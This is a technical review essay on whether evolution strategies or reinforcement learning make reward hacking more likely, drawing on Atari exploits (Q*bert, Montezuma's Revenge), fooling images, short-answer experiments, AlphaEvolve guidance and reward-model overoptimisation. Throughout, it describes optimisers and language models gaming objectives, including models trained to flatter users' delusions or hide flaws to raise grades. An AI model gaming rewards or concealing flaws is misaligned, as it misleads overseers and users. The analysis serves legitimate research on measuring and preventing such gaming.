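Qiu and colleagues say that GRPO "sometimes" hacked the reward, but they give no count and leave the hacked runs out of the table's averages. If each standard deviation comes from at least two remaining runs, one or two of the four runs hacked the reward in each of the two affected settings. That makes two to four hacked runs out of eight, compared with none out of eight for the evolution strategy at the two noise levels in the table.

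If the optimiser made no difference and the hacked runs fell at random among these 16, the chance that all of them would be GRPO runs is 23% for two hacked runs and 4% for four. The evidence that the optimiser matters is therefore weak in the first case and fairly good in the second. Even if an evolution strategy hacked the reward in a quarter of its runs on average, there would be a 10% chance of seeing no hacking in eight runs.

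Leaving out the hacked runs also distorts the comparison of KL divergence. The GRPO runs without a penalty moved less from the starting model than those with a penalty of 0.0167, although a penalty should reduce this movement. The hacked runs had probably moved furthest, so removing them lowered the average. The difference could also be due to chance, because the standard deviations are large.

The evolution strategy may have avoided nonsense only because it changed the model's outputs less than GRPO did. At a noise level of 0.001, its KL divergence was less than a third of that of any GRPO setting in the table. At 0.0015, however, its KL divergence was almost as high as that of the unpenalised GRPO runs that did not hack, and it earned the highest reward. This is some evidence that smaller changes alone do not explain the result. A better comparison would include the hacked runs and match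 the two methods on KL divergence throughout training.

A small change to GRPO's objective also got rid of the nonsense. Raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.0167 was enough, and the average reward did not fall. Since "8" and "#" earn the same reward, a penalty only has to break a tie. A model that always gives an answer to which the starting model assigned probability $p_0$ has a KL divergence of

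$$\ln\frac{1}{p_0}$$

over the whole answer. If the correct answer had a starting probability of one in 100 and the nonsense one in 10,000, their divergences would be 4.6 and 9.2, so any positive penalty would favour the correct answer. With four runs per setting, the exact strength at which the nonsense disappeared could be luck. But with the optimiser held fixed, a slightly different objective had the same visible effect as switching to evolution.

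Qiu and colleagues looked for meaningless symbols, which are only one form of the exploit. Another is a short but wrong answer, such as "Rome" for the capital of France. The researchers used KL divergence as a stand-in for how well a model still answers questions, and did not report the share of correct answers. The evolution strategy may therefore have produced plausible wrong answers that they did not count.

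### What longer training or a stronger exploit would show

Neither optimiser came close to the maximum reward. If the reward scale is linear, the best average in the table, 0.919, corresponds to an error of about 160 characters, and no reference answer in the test is longer than five characters. On the same scale, a model that replied "8" to every test question would be off by less than two characters on average and would score 0.999. Perhaps most answers were about the right length and a few were very long.

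GRPO also hacked only where it optimised the reward strongly. With learning rates of 0.000002 and 0.000003, its rewards stayed close to the starting model's whatever the penalty. Most of its answers approached the ideal length only with a learning rate of 0.000005 and a weak penalty, the same settings in which it hacked.

Training the evolution strategy for longer would show whether it avoids the exploit or reaches it later. If its reward rose to 0.99 and its answers stayed correct, unfinished optimisation could no longer explain why it had not found the exploit. If it began to give nonsense answers as it cut the last few characters, it would only have delayed the exploit.

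Correct answers can also earn a perfect score, so a stronger test would make the exploit worth more than any honest answer. If the reward were minus the length of the answer, for example, an empty answer would beat "Paris" by five characters, or 0.0025 on the same scale. This difference is tiny compared with the errors in the experiment, but standardising the scores would magnify it once all the copies gave short answers. Any optimiser that reached the maximum would have to game this reward. An evolution strategy that kept answering "Paris" would have stopped short of the maximum. That would be useful to a designer who wanted correct answers, but it would also show a limit on how well the method optimises.

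The test would be clearer if nonsense received 10% more reward than the best honest answer. If the evolution strategy's reward stopped rising and it still avoided nonsense, the case for a protective effect would be much stronger. If it adopted the exploit as often as GRPO did, the original difference probably depended on the tie in reward between honest and dishonest answers.

### Damage to skills that the reward does not measure

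Several papers from 2026 examine other effects of evolution strategies on language models. They did not measure gaming, but they are relevant to the idea that evolution preserves the starting model's good behaviour.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the Countdown number puzzle, using either an evolution strategy or GRPO. The evolution strategy had nearly reached its best accuracy after about 200 iterations. As training continued, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, kept declining and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the score stayed stable. After 500 iterations, the evolution strategy had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO, and Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to this movement.

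In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that most parameter changes contribute little and that the gains come from a small set of larger changes. With suitable training settings, their models largely kept their other abilities, so they disagree about the cause of the earlier forgetting and attribute it to overfitting on small training sets. Abdi and colleagues had used 200 examples per task. The short-answers experiment used two, so overfitting could be a serious problem there too, and eight simple test questions would reveal only part of it.

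Hoy and colleagues tested whether the evolution strategy also has a low KL divergence in other settings, comparing it with GRPO without a penalty. On Countdown, its divergence was 0.21, compared with 0.38 for GRPO. But when they trained the model on several tasks in turn, the evolution strategy had a larger effect on the tasks not being trained at the time. Mathematics training changed the model's chemistry outputs by 0.62 with the evolution strategy and by 0.01 with GRPO. On average, the change on other tasks was 53% as large as the change on the trained task for the evolution strategy, and 23% for GRPO, although the figures varied widely over three random seeds. A model trained with an evolution strategy can therefore stay close to the starting model on its training questions while drifting from it on others.

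Hoy and colleagues also moved the starting model's weights in a straight line towards those of each trained model and beyond. Accuracy rose quickly in GRPO's direction and fell soon after the trained solution, while it improved gradually over a much longer distance in the evolution strategy's direction. This fits the idea that evolution strategies find broad solutions. But GRPO's solution was narrow in this direction even though it was a genuine solution, as measured by accuracy on the task. A preference for broad regions could therefore steer an optimiser away from some good solutions as well as from exploits.

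### Keeping rare answers, including bad ones

Evolution strategies also seem to preserve a wider range of answers. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), who work at the same laboratory as several of the researchers behind the short-answers experiment, trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. On school mathematics problems, the evolution strategy usually caught up with reinforcement learning at two attempts and did better with more. With enough attempts, some of the starting models solved more problems than their versions trained with reinforcement learning, but none solved more than their versions trained with the evolution strategy.

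Ba and colleagues found the same pattern. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the model trained on school mathematics with GRPO solved fewer problems than the starting model at both 16 and 32 attempts. The evolution strategy raised average success at 1, 16 and 32 attempts, though GRPO raised it more at a single attempt.

Part of Ba and colleagues' explanation is that perturbed copies differ in what they can do. If copy $i$ gives a correct answer with probability $p_i$ and each of $N$ copies answers once, the chance of at least one correct answer is

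$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)\;\ge\;1-(1-\bar p)^N$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. The right-hand side is the chance for a single model that answers $N$ times with probability $\bar p$. The mathematics is the same if $p_i$ is the probability of an exploit. Suppose one copy in ten uses an exploit half the time and the others never do. Ten answers, one from each copy, contain the exploit with a probability of 50%. Ten answers from a single model with the same average rate of 5% contain it with a probability of 40%. A varied set of copies may thus help an evolution strategy discover exploits, which is the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues suggest.

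The difference in coverage could also affect how easy gaming is to detect. GRPO tends to concentrate on a few answers, so one run may produce nonsense nearly every time and another never. An evolution strategy that keeps a wider range of answers might leave a little nonsense in every run. Qiu and colleagues sampled 160 test answers per model, 20 for each question. If 0.5% of a model's answers were nonsense, 160 samples would include none about 45% of the time. Coverage studies count correct solutions, so they are not direct evidence that this happens with exploits.

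### One model and one form of reinforcement learning

The short-answers experiment compared the evolution strategy with only one other optimiser, GRPO, on a single model, and rankings of optimisers can change with the implementation. On the Countdown task, Qiu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 37.3% accuracy with an evolution strategy and at most 27.8% with standard GRPO. Abdi and colleagues used the same evolution code, model and task, and got 53.0% with the evolution strategy and 56.4% with GRPO. They suggest that differences in the GRPO implementation, the training settings or the evaluation may explain the reversal.

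The starting model can also reverse a ranking on gaming itself. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares GRPO with A2C, another policy-gradient method, on rewards learned from human preferences. It identifies hacking by a rising reward with a stagnant or falling win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's answer. Without the paper's proposed remedy, three of the models behaved as follows:

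| Starting model | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | clear hacking | stable, with mild divergence late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | no clear hacking | sustained hacking |
| Qwen3-4B | no sustained hacking | no sustained hacking |

GRPO would have looked safer in an experiment on Gemma alone, and A2C in one on Llama alone. This resembles the crossover in which the result depends on the combination, although here the starting model changes.

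*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar reversal with model size. At two billion parameters, GRPO was much more resistant to hacking than two other reinforcement learning methods, DAPO and RLOO. At eight billion, DAPO had the lowest gaming rate, at 45.5%, and RLOO remained the most vulnerable. The paper attributes GRPO's resistance to its standardised rewards, which reduce the effect of extreme scores. Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy also standardises its scores, so standardisation cannot explain why the evolution strategy hacked less than GRPO.

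No published study appears to have repeated the short-answers experiment with other models or more runs. The nearest comparisons use evolution to change text rather than the model's parameters. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) includes an evolutionary search over written strategies alongside GRPO. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with GEPA, which evolves a model's instructions by having a second language model rewrite them. The second model seemed to avoid proposing exploits, probably because of its safety training, so the researchers had to ask for them explicitly. A low gaming rate in this kind of search could come from the model that writes the candidates, so it would not support Qiu and colleagues' explanations, which depend on noise in the parameters.

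## Whether a more diverse population finds more exploits

An evolution strategy merges the perturbed copies of its policy into a single new policy after every generation. Other evolutionary methods carry several distinct candidates forward, and some deliberately protect unusual ones. Since an optimiser can only adopt an exploit that at least one of its candidates uses, a more varied population ought to find more exploits.

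Variety should matter most for exploits that take several steps to reach. A *precursor* is a behaviour that earns little in itself but brings an exploit within reach. Whether it survives depends on how the method chooses what to keep:

| Method | What it carries forward | When a low-scoring precursor survives |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | one centre | hardly ever, because the update favours higher-scoring copies |
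| Genetic algorithm | the best few networks | if it still ranks among the best few |
| Novelty search | the most unusual networks | while its behaviour remains unusual |
| MAP-Elites | the best solution in each cell | while nothing better occupies its cell |

A genetic algorithm can keep a diverse set of parents, but it selects only on score, so the descendants of one good network may soon make up the whole population.

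### How an archive preserves the steps towards an exploit

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge shows why precursors matter. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then a platform, climb down again, dodge an enemy and climb another ladder before collecting the first reward, a key. DQN, the Q-learning method, scored zero after 200 million frames of training.

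Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, introduced an algorithm for games of this kind. It resembles MAP-Elites, but its cells stand for situations in the game instead of types of solution. The algorithm shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and treats all screens that look identical at that resolution as one cell. The archive starts with only the opening screen, and the search then repeats four steps:

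1. Pick a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones, such as those it has seldom visited. Every cell keeps some chance of selection.
2. Restore the game to the state saved for that cell.
3. Play random actions for 100 frames, with a 95% chance at each frame of repeating the previous action.
4. Save every new cell, together with the game state, the score and the actions that led there. If the archive already contains the cell, replace its entry only if the new route has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.

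This phase uses no neural network. A second phase trains one with PPO to match the best sequences when the game behaves less predictably.

Saving intermediate states can greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. Suppose an exploit lies behind three unrewarded steps, and random play completes each step once in 1,000 attempts. A search that always starts from the beginning succeeds once in a billion attempts. An archive saves the state after each step, so a search that always continues from the newest saved state needs about 1,000 attempts per step, or 3,000 in total. Even if it picks that state only 1% of the time, it needs about 300,000. The same applies to intended rewards that lie behind long sequences, so an archive does not specifically favour exploits.

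Restoring saved states can also preserve a lucky success that no policy could repeat. *First return, then explore* describes a hypothetical robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a safe overpass some distance away. The search can find a way straight across by saving the robot's position after each lucky step through the traffic, and this shorter route then replaces the safe one in the archive. A version that had to return to each cell with a learned policy would usually fail in the traffic, so it would be more likely to learn the overpass route.

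### The treasure-room bug

Ecoffet and colleagues ran the search 100 times on Montezuma's Revenge, and 57 runs completed the first level. In 51 of those 57 (89%), the highest-scoring sequence exploited a little-known bug. A particular series of actions in the treasure room, the last room of the level, stops the game from moving the player to the next level, and gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing for as long as the player stays.

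Reinforcement learning methods seldom had the opportunity to exploit this bug. At the time, standard methods scored 2,500 points or less and never completed the level, even with up to 22 billion frames of play. Among methods with an added bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, one completed it in 10% of its runs. A method that cannot reach the treasure room will have a gaming rate of zero on this bug, but that rate is not evidence of what the method would do there.

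Ecoffet and colleagues discarded every sequence in the archive that triggered the bug and still had a high-scoring one left from each of the 57 runs. They trained five policies on ten of these sequences each, and all five learned to complete the level. If they had chosen sequences by score alone, nearly nine in ten of their examples would have contained the bug. The diverse search therefore found the exploit in most runs, but it also found sequences without the bug that the designers could use instead.

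A population can also find exploits without staying diverse for long. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) send a group of "particles" through a game with random actions. When a particle fails, the algorithm moves it to the position of the current winner. The winner is the surviving particle with the most reward, with ties broken in favour of less familiar situations. From time to time, the algorithm moves the whole group to the winner's position. If a particle becomes the winner through an exploit, the others soon continue from the same place. On Montezuma's Revenge, Mhammedi and Cohan had to block a newly discovered bug by counting one more situation as a failure.

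A search can find an exploit without an archive or a population if the exploit lies on the direct route to a reward. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a test level in which one wall had no collision mesh, the invisible surface that stops characters from passing through. A reinforcement learning agent soon learned to walk through the wall to reach its goals faster. A scripted agent that followed the level's navigation map did not use the shortcut.

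### A million points in Q\*bert

The best-known exploit by an evolution strategy, in the Atari game Q\*bert, came from a population with no mechanism for preserving diversity. The player hops around a pyramid of platforms and must land on every one to finish a level while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained networks to play this and seven other Atari games with two evolution strategies, the canonical one and their own implementation of OpenAI-ES. In each generation, the optimiser scored 798 offspring of a network with 1.7 million parameters. They ran each method three times on each game, using 400 processors for ten hours per run.

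They then tested each final policy on 30 games of Q\*bert, which began with up to 30 random idle steps. The table shows average scores with standard deviations:

| Run | Canonical evolution strategy | OpenAI-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| Middle | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| Lowest | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 4,300 ± 0 |

In one canonical run, the policy completed the first level and then hopped between platforms, apparently at random. The second level did not start, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why.

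The same policy scored low in 22 of its 30 test games. Eight games at about 980,000 points and 22 at a few thousand would produce the average and the huge standard deviation in the table. Gaming therefore occurred in one of the three canonical training runs, in 27% of that policy's test games, and in 9% of the 90 test games played by all three canonical policies.

No OpenAI-ES run reached a comparable score. Both methods scored the same number of offspring around a single centre, so the difference does not come from a deliberately diverse population. One possible cause is how much a single lucky copy counts. The canonical strategy gives the $i$-th best of its 50 surviving offspring the weight

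$$w_i = \frac{\ln 50.5 - \ln i}{\sum_{j=1}^{50}\,(\ln 50.5 - \ln j)}$$

In the canonical update, the best copy gets 8.2% of the total weight. OpenAI-ES weights all 798 copies by rank, so the best one gets about 0.25%. A copy that happened to find the bug would therefore have had a share about 33 times as large in the canonical update.

The experiment is too small to test this explanation. If the two methods were equally likely to find and keep the bug, there would still be a 50% chance that the one run that did so was a canonical run. None of the three OpenAI-ES runs did so, but at the usual 95% level that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 63%.

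The canonical strategy also found an exploit that did not rely on a bug. After collecting some points at the start, the player stopped trying to finish the level and waited for an enemy to come close. The player then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. The player lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so the cycle could repeat indefinitely.

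On other games, the less varied population often settled on a simple behaviour. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs of both strategies learned to dive to the bottom and fire left and right until the oxygen ran out. Evolution strategies similarly settled on fixed positions in Centipede and Breakout. More variety might have helped those runs find something better, whether legitimate play or an exploit.

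### What clipped rewards and lost lives change

Reinforcement learning seems to have missed the Q\*bert bug. *First return, then explore* compares 23 earlier algorithms and variants, whose best average score on Q\*bert was 26,172. The paper's own archive search reached 999,975, but how it got that score is unknown. Such a high score suggests the bug, but the search also scored just under a million on Asterix, Frostbite and several other games.

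This does not show that evolution was responsible, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning of their own, and the usual settings for reinforcement learning on Atari games change the objective. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) examines several of these settings.

*Reward clipping* cuts every reward to between −1 and 1 before it reaches the optimiser. Many small rewards then add up to more than a single large one. In Bowling, agents trained this way learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and they attribute some of their players' unusual tactics to this. In Alien, for instance, the player picked up an item that made it invincible and went to the place where enemies appear, to collect the reward for killing each new one.

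Clipping limits each reward to 1 point before the rewards are added up, whereas an evolution strategy ranks the totals, so the two have different effects. Suppose the Q\*bert bug gave a million points in 1,000 rewards of 1,000, while ordinary play earned 16,675 points in rewards of 25. The bug would score about 60 times as much as ordinary play in raw points, but only about 1.5 times as much with clipping (1,000 against 667). If the bug gave the same million points in 100 rewards of 10,000, ordinary play would score higher with clipping. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not report the size of the individual rewards, so we can't tell from their results how attractive the bug would be to an agent with clipped rewards.

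A second setting is whether training episodes end when the player loses its first life. They do in DQN and two of its successors, Rainbow and IQN, although all three test the player on whole games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let training episodes continue, so that players could learn strategies that span several lives. Enemy-baiting spans several lives, so if the episode ends at the first lost life, the player gets the points for one enemy and nothing afterwards. The cycle earns nothing extra under that objective, whichever optimiser is used.

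Reinforcement learning also usually discounts later rewards. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, points that arrive 500 steps ahead count for

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%$$

of their face value. An evolution strategy can simply add up the whole score. The bug in Q\*bert paid nothing until the player had finished a level, so discounting could make it less attractive at the moments when the player has to prepare for it.

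Differences in settings can matter as much as differences between algorithms. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, without the signal for a lost life, and with all 18 joystick actions available in every game. On a scale from random play (0%) to the human world record (100%), its median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61%. That drop of about 1.6 percentage points is close to the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and the much older DQN under equal settings. These scores measure performance, not how often agents find exploits, but a comparison of exploits across papers could likewise mistake a change of settings for an effect of the optimiser.

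Agents trained by reinforcement learning fall into loops as well. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and Toromanoff and colleagues' agent used this to collect the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. The researchers saw very similar behaviour in four other games. These loops earned poor scores by human standards, whereas the Q\*bert bug earned an enormous one.

### Losing lives on purpose in Montezuma's Revenge

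When losing a life has no penalty, a policy-gradient method can also learn to exploit that. *First return, then explore* describes a version of Go-Explore that cannot restore saved states. This version uses PPO to train a policy that travels back to each cell in the archive. The policy earns 1 point for each intermediate cell and 3 for the last one, plus the game's own rewards, clipped to between −2 and 2.

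In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy learned to sacrifice lives because dying let it bypass hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. As a result, it often reached the treasure room on its last life, and a bug in the software that runs the game stops a player on its last life from moving to the next level. The researchers solved this without changing the optimiser. They ended each episode at the first death, which removed the advantage of dying.

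This may not count as an exploit, since a human player might also trade a life for time. The case still weakens the idea that strategies spanning several lives are unique to evolution, because PPO learned one when episodes continued after a death and dying carried no penalty. The experiment does not show how much the archive contributed, because the method combined an archive with PPO from the start.

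### Different searches for images that fool a classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used evolution and gradient ascent to search for images that a neural network would confidently assign to a given category, such as starfish or baseball. Both methods had the same objective, the network's confidence. The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, but both methods produced images that people could not recognise, although the network labelled them with near certainty.

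The evolutionary search used MAP-Elites, with one place in the archive for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At each step it altered a random image from the archive, and the network scored the result. The new image replaced the stored image in every category where it scored higher. An image with a low score for starfish could therefore have descendants with a high score for baseball.

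Gradient ascent started from the average training image with a little noise added. It then changed the pixels in the direction that raised the network's confidence fastest. The searches gave the following results on ImageNet:

| Search | How it builds an image | Confidence reached | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | sets each pixel separately | median 21.59% after 20,000 generations, but at least 99% in 45 categories | like television static |
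| MAP-Elites | a small network computes colour from position | median 88.11% after 5,000 generations | regular patterns, often with repeated motifs |
| Gradient ascent | sets each pixel separately | 99.99%, the level at which the search stopped | mostly unrecognisable, and unlike either kind of evolved image |

All three searches exploited a weakness in the classifier itself. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, and that each category's region is far larger than the part real photographs occupy. If so, these exploits are broad regions rather than the narrow spikes that a blurred landscape would hide. The images also fooled other networks to some extent. A second network that differed only in its random starting weights gave about 64% of the evolved images the same label as the first, though both networks were at least 99%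 confident for only 6%.

Both the search and the way it built images affected which exploits appeared. The same evolutionary method produced two kinds of image that looked nothing alike. Evolution and gradient ascent also began from different starting points, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of the optimiser. The experiment does not compare evolution with reinforcement learning either. Gradient ascent calculated how the network's confidence depended on each pixel, which requires access to the objective's internals, whereas a policy gradient method uses only the score.

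Diversity was not necessary for finding the exploits either. Nguyen and colleagues report that an ordinary evolutionary search, run on one category at a time, gave the same results. They chose MAP-Elites, whose archive let them search for a thousand exploits at once, because it was computationally more efficient.

### What a collection of anecdotes can establish

Much of evolution's reputation for exploiting loopholes comes from stories like those Lehman and colleagues collected in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, received 90 submissions and picked 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. Because they also checked the facts, the collection is good evidence that particular exploits existed and that an evolutionary search found them.

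"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" doesn't show how often evolution finds exploits, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing surprising happened. Lehman and colleagues sort its 32 anecdotes into four groups: badly specified fitness functions, software or hardware bugs that evolution exposed, results that exceeded expectations, and solutions that resembled ones found in nature. Only the first two consist mainly of exploits, and a solution that exceeds expectations may be exactly what the designer wanted.

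The number of published stories about a method depends on three quantities:

$$\text{stories} = \text{runs} \times \text{gaming rate} \times \text{share written up}$$

Suppose researchers in one field carry out 100,000 runs, 1% of which game the objective, and write up one in 50 of those cases, which makes 20 stories. Researchers in another field carry out 10,000 runs with a gaming rate of 10% and write up one case in 500, which makes two stories. The first field has ten times as many stories even though its gaming rate is a tenth as high.

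The share of exploits that researchers write up may also differ between fields for reasons unrelated to the optimiser. Lehman and colleagues explain that most researchers treated such results as a nuisance, fixed the bug and moved on, so the stories spread mainly by word of mouth. Their call for examples reached people who work on evolution. The later collection by Dharna and colleagues includes cases from reinforcement learning, such as the StarCraft agents that fled the battlefield, but it doesn't give a total from which to calculate a rate either.

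The anecdotes may also overlap with the published cases. The collection lists everyone who co-wrote a selected submission as an author, including Chrabaszcz and Hutter from the Q\*bert study and all three researchers from the work on fooling images. Treating the collection as independent support for those studies could count the same events twice.

### When a language model writes the variants

Newer evolutionary systems use a language model instead of random mutation to propose changes. Researchers have used them to search for many kinds of text, including strategies that exploit regulatory loopholes. To improve computer programs, Google's AlphaEvolve has a language model rewrite part of a program, scores the result with an automatic evaluator, and uses the better programs as material for further rewriting.

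Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of guidance for AlphaEvolve's users, warns of three risks. The first arises when the objective adds up several weighted scores:

$$\text{objective} = w_1S_1 + w_2S_2 + w_3S_3$$

If $S_2$ is easy to raise, AlphaEvolve may raise it and neglect the other two scores. The guidance is to lower the weight of $S_2$ and to expect two or three trial runs before the weights are right.

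Another risk is treating a constraint as a penalty, making the objective the score minus $w$ times the violation. If breaking the constraint raises the score by 10 and the violation measures 4, breaking it raises the objective whenever $w$ is below 2.5. Google Cloud advises using a much larger penalty and, if that fails, adding an instruction to the problem description that solutions violating the constraint are invalid whatever their score.

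The remaining risk is that a program exploits the evaluator itself, through rounding errors in extreme cases or test data that have leaked into the program. The recommended remedy is to fix the random seeds, so that the evaluator always gives the same program the same score, and to check the winning programs on data the search never used. The check on unused data matters partly because a program can become tuned to the fixed seeds.

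Google Cloud also lists general precautions. The evaluator should reject programs that use certain commands, including those that give access to the operating system, and check that the code outside the editable section is unchanged. It should run each program twice on the same input to see whether the outputs match. A program that finishes within microseconds has probably stored the answer instead of computing it. A ban on operating-system commands would make it much harder for a program to delete the files that hold the correct answers, as happened with GenProg.

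Almost all of this advice is about changing the objective, the evaluator or the programs that the evaluator accepts. One exception is the instruction about invalid solutions, which influences the variants that the language model proposes. None of the advice recommends a less diverse population or a different rule for selecting programs. This is only weak evidence that exploits depend mainly on the objective, since guidance for users tends to concentrate on the parts that users write.

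Another precaution is to keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model cannot see. Unlike random mutation, which cannot use such a file, a language model could read it and write a working exploit immediately, without any precursors for an archive to preserve.

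## Comparing methods that are given the same amount of search

One method can find more exploits than another simply because it searches more. Best-of-n sampling makes this easy to see because its only setting is the number of samples, $n$. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are good, 0.1% are exploits that the scorer ranks above the good answers, and the rest are poor. Best-of-n then returns an exploit with probability $1-0.999^n$ and a good answer with probability $0.999^n-0.899^n$:

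| Samples | Good answer | Exploit | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 34% |
| 44 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The share of good answers peaks at about 44 samples and then falls as exploits replace them. Two research groups using 44 and 1,000 samples would report gaming rates of 4% and 63% for the same method, model and objective.

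Unequal search also affects the comparison in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, which tested GEPA, the method that evolves a model's instructions, against reinforcement learning on three tasks with known exploits. One task rewarded the model for agreeing with the delusional beliefs of trusting users. In another, the model could raise its grade by not disclosing flaws in its answer. On each of these two tasks, only one of nine ordinary GEPA runs produced instructions that led to the exploit in more than 60% of test cases. But GEPA stopped after 1,000 scored attempts, and reinforcement learning used roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model.

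GEPA could have fallen short because its search was too brief or because written instructions cannot produce the behaviour that earns the most reward. The researchers then showed GEPA high-scoring responses from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. On the task about hiding flaws, this raised the final reward by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Better instructions therefore existed than GEPA had found unaided, so at least part of the shortfall on that task came from the search. In two of the three tasks, however, no instructions fully matched reinforcement learning, so written instructions may have limits too.

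### What a comparison can hold equal

Researchers can equalise search effort in at least four ways, and each leaves something unequal:

| Held equal | What it controls | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | how many attempts the objective scores | how much each score teaches the optimiser |
| Compute | the cost of the whole search | how many attempts that cost pays for |
| KL divergence | how far the output probabilities have moved | whether they moved towards exploits |
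| Score reached | how well the optimiser has succeeded | how much search it needed |

Two optimisers can use the same number of evaluations and get different amounts of information. If an evolution strategy has 30 copies of the model answer two questions each, and GRPO samples 30 answers to each of the same two questions, both use 60 answers, but the evolution strategy learns from 30 totals and GRPO from 60 separate rewards. Equal compute tends to favour the evolution strategy, because it doesn't differentiate the network and can use the compute this saves for more attempts. With GEPA, counting only calls to the model being optimised also omits the work of the second, more capable model that writes the instructions.

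KL divergence is a poor measure of how much a method has gamed the objective. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, of which the scorer wrongly rewards one. A policy that lowers the probability of this output to 15% and shifts most of the rest to a single other output has a KL divergence of about 0.28 from the starting policy. A policy that raises the probability to 40% and leaves the others nearly as they were uses the exploit more than twice as often, yet its divergence is 0.013, less than a twentieth as large.

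An apparent difference between methods can disappear when they are compared at the same score. Wahi gives a second example, with five outputs and a scorer that overrates two rare, low-quality ones. A flexible method, which stands in for training, multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. As $\lambda$ grows, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at $\lambda = 20$, the largest value. With best-of-n, the true reward peaks at about 0.68, then falls to 0.10 at 4,096 samples, the largest number.

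Best-of-n looks much more prone to gaming at these endpoints only because its search went further. With 51 samples, its average score matches the flexible method's endpoint score of 0.923, and the true rewards are nearly equal, at 0.395 for best-of-n and 0.398 for the flexible method. When Wahi made the scorer overrate the most common output instead, both methods lost true reward from the start. In this example, true reward depends heavily on which outputs the scorer overrates, and hardly at all on which of these two methods is used when their scores are equal.

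A designer may still care how many attempts a method needs to reach a given score. If one method needs 1,000 times as many attempts as another before exploits take over, it is safer at any number of attempts below that, even if the two methods behave identically at equal scores.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against the same learned reward models, using best-of-n and PPO. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those comparisons. Both methods optimised only a proxy's score, while the researchers tracked the gold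 score as the true reward.

Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each, using $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d)$$

In each curve, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the loss that builds up as the optimiser exploits the proxy's errors. The reinforcement learning curve is probably inaccurate very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

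The two shapes imply different rates of decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. These ratios do not depend on $\alpha$ or $\beta$.

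For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence from the number of samples:

$$\text{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With 1,000 samples, the KL divergence is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). With 60,000 samples it is about 10 nats, so 60 times as much sampling adds only about 4 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions at 60,000.

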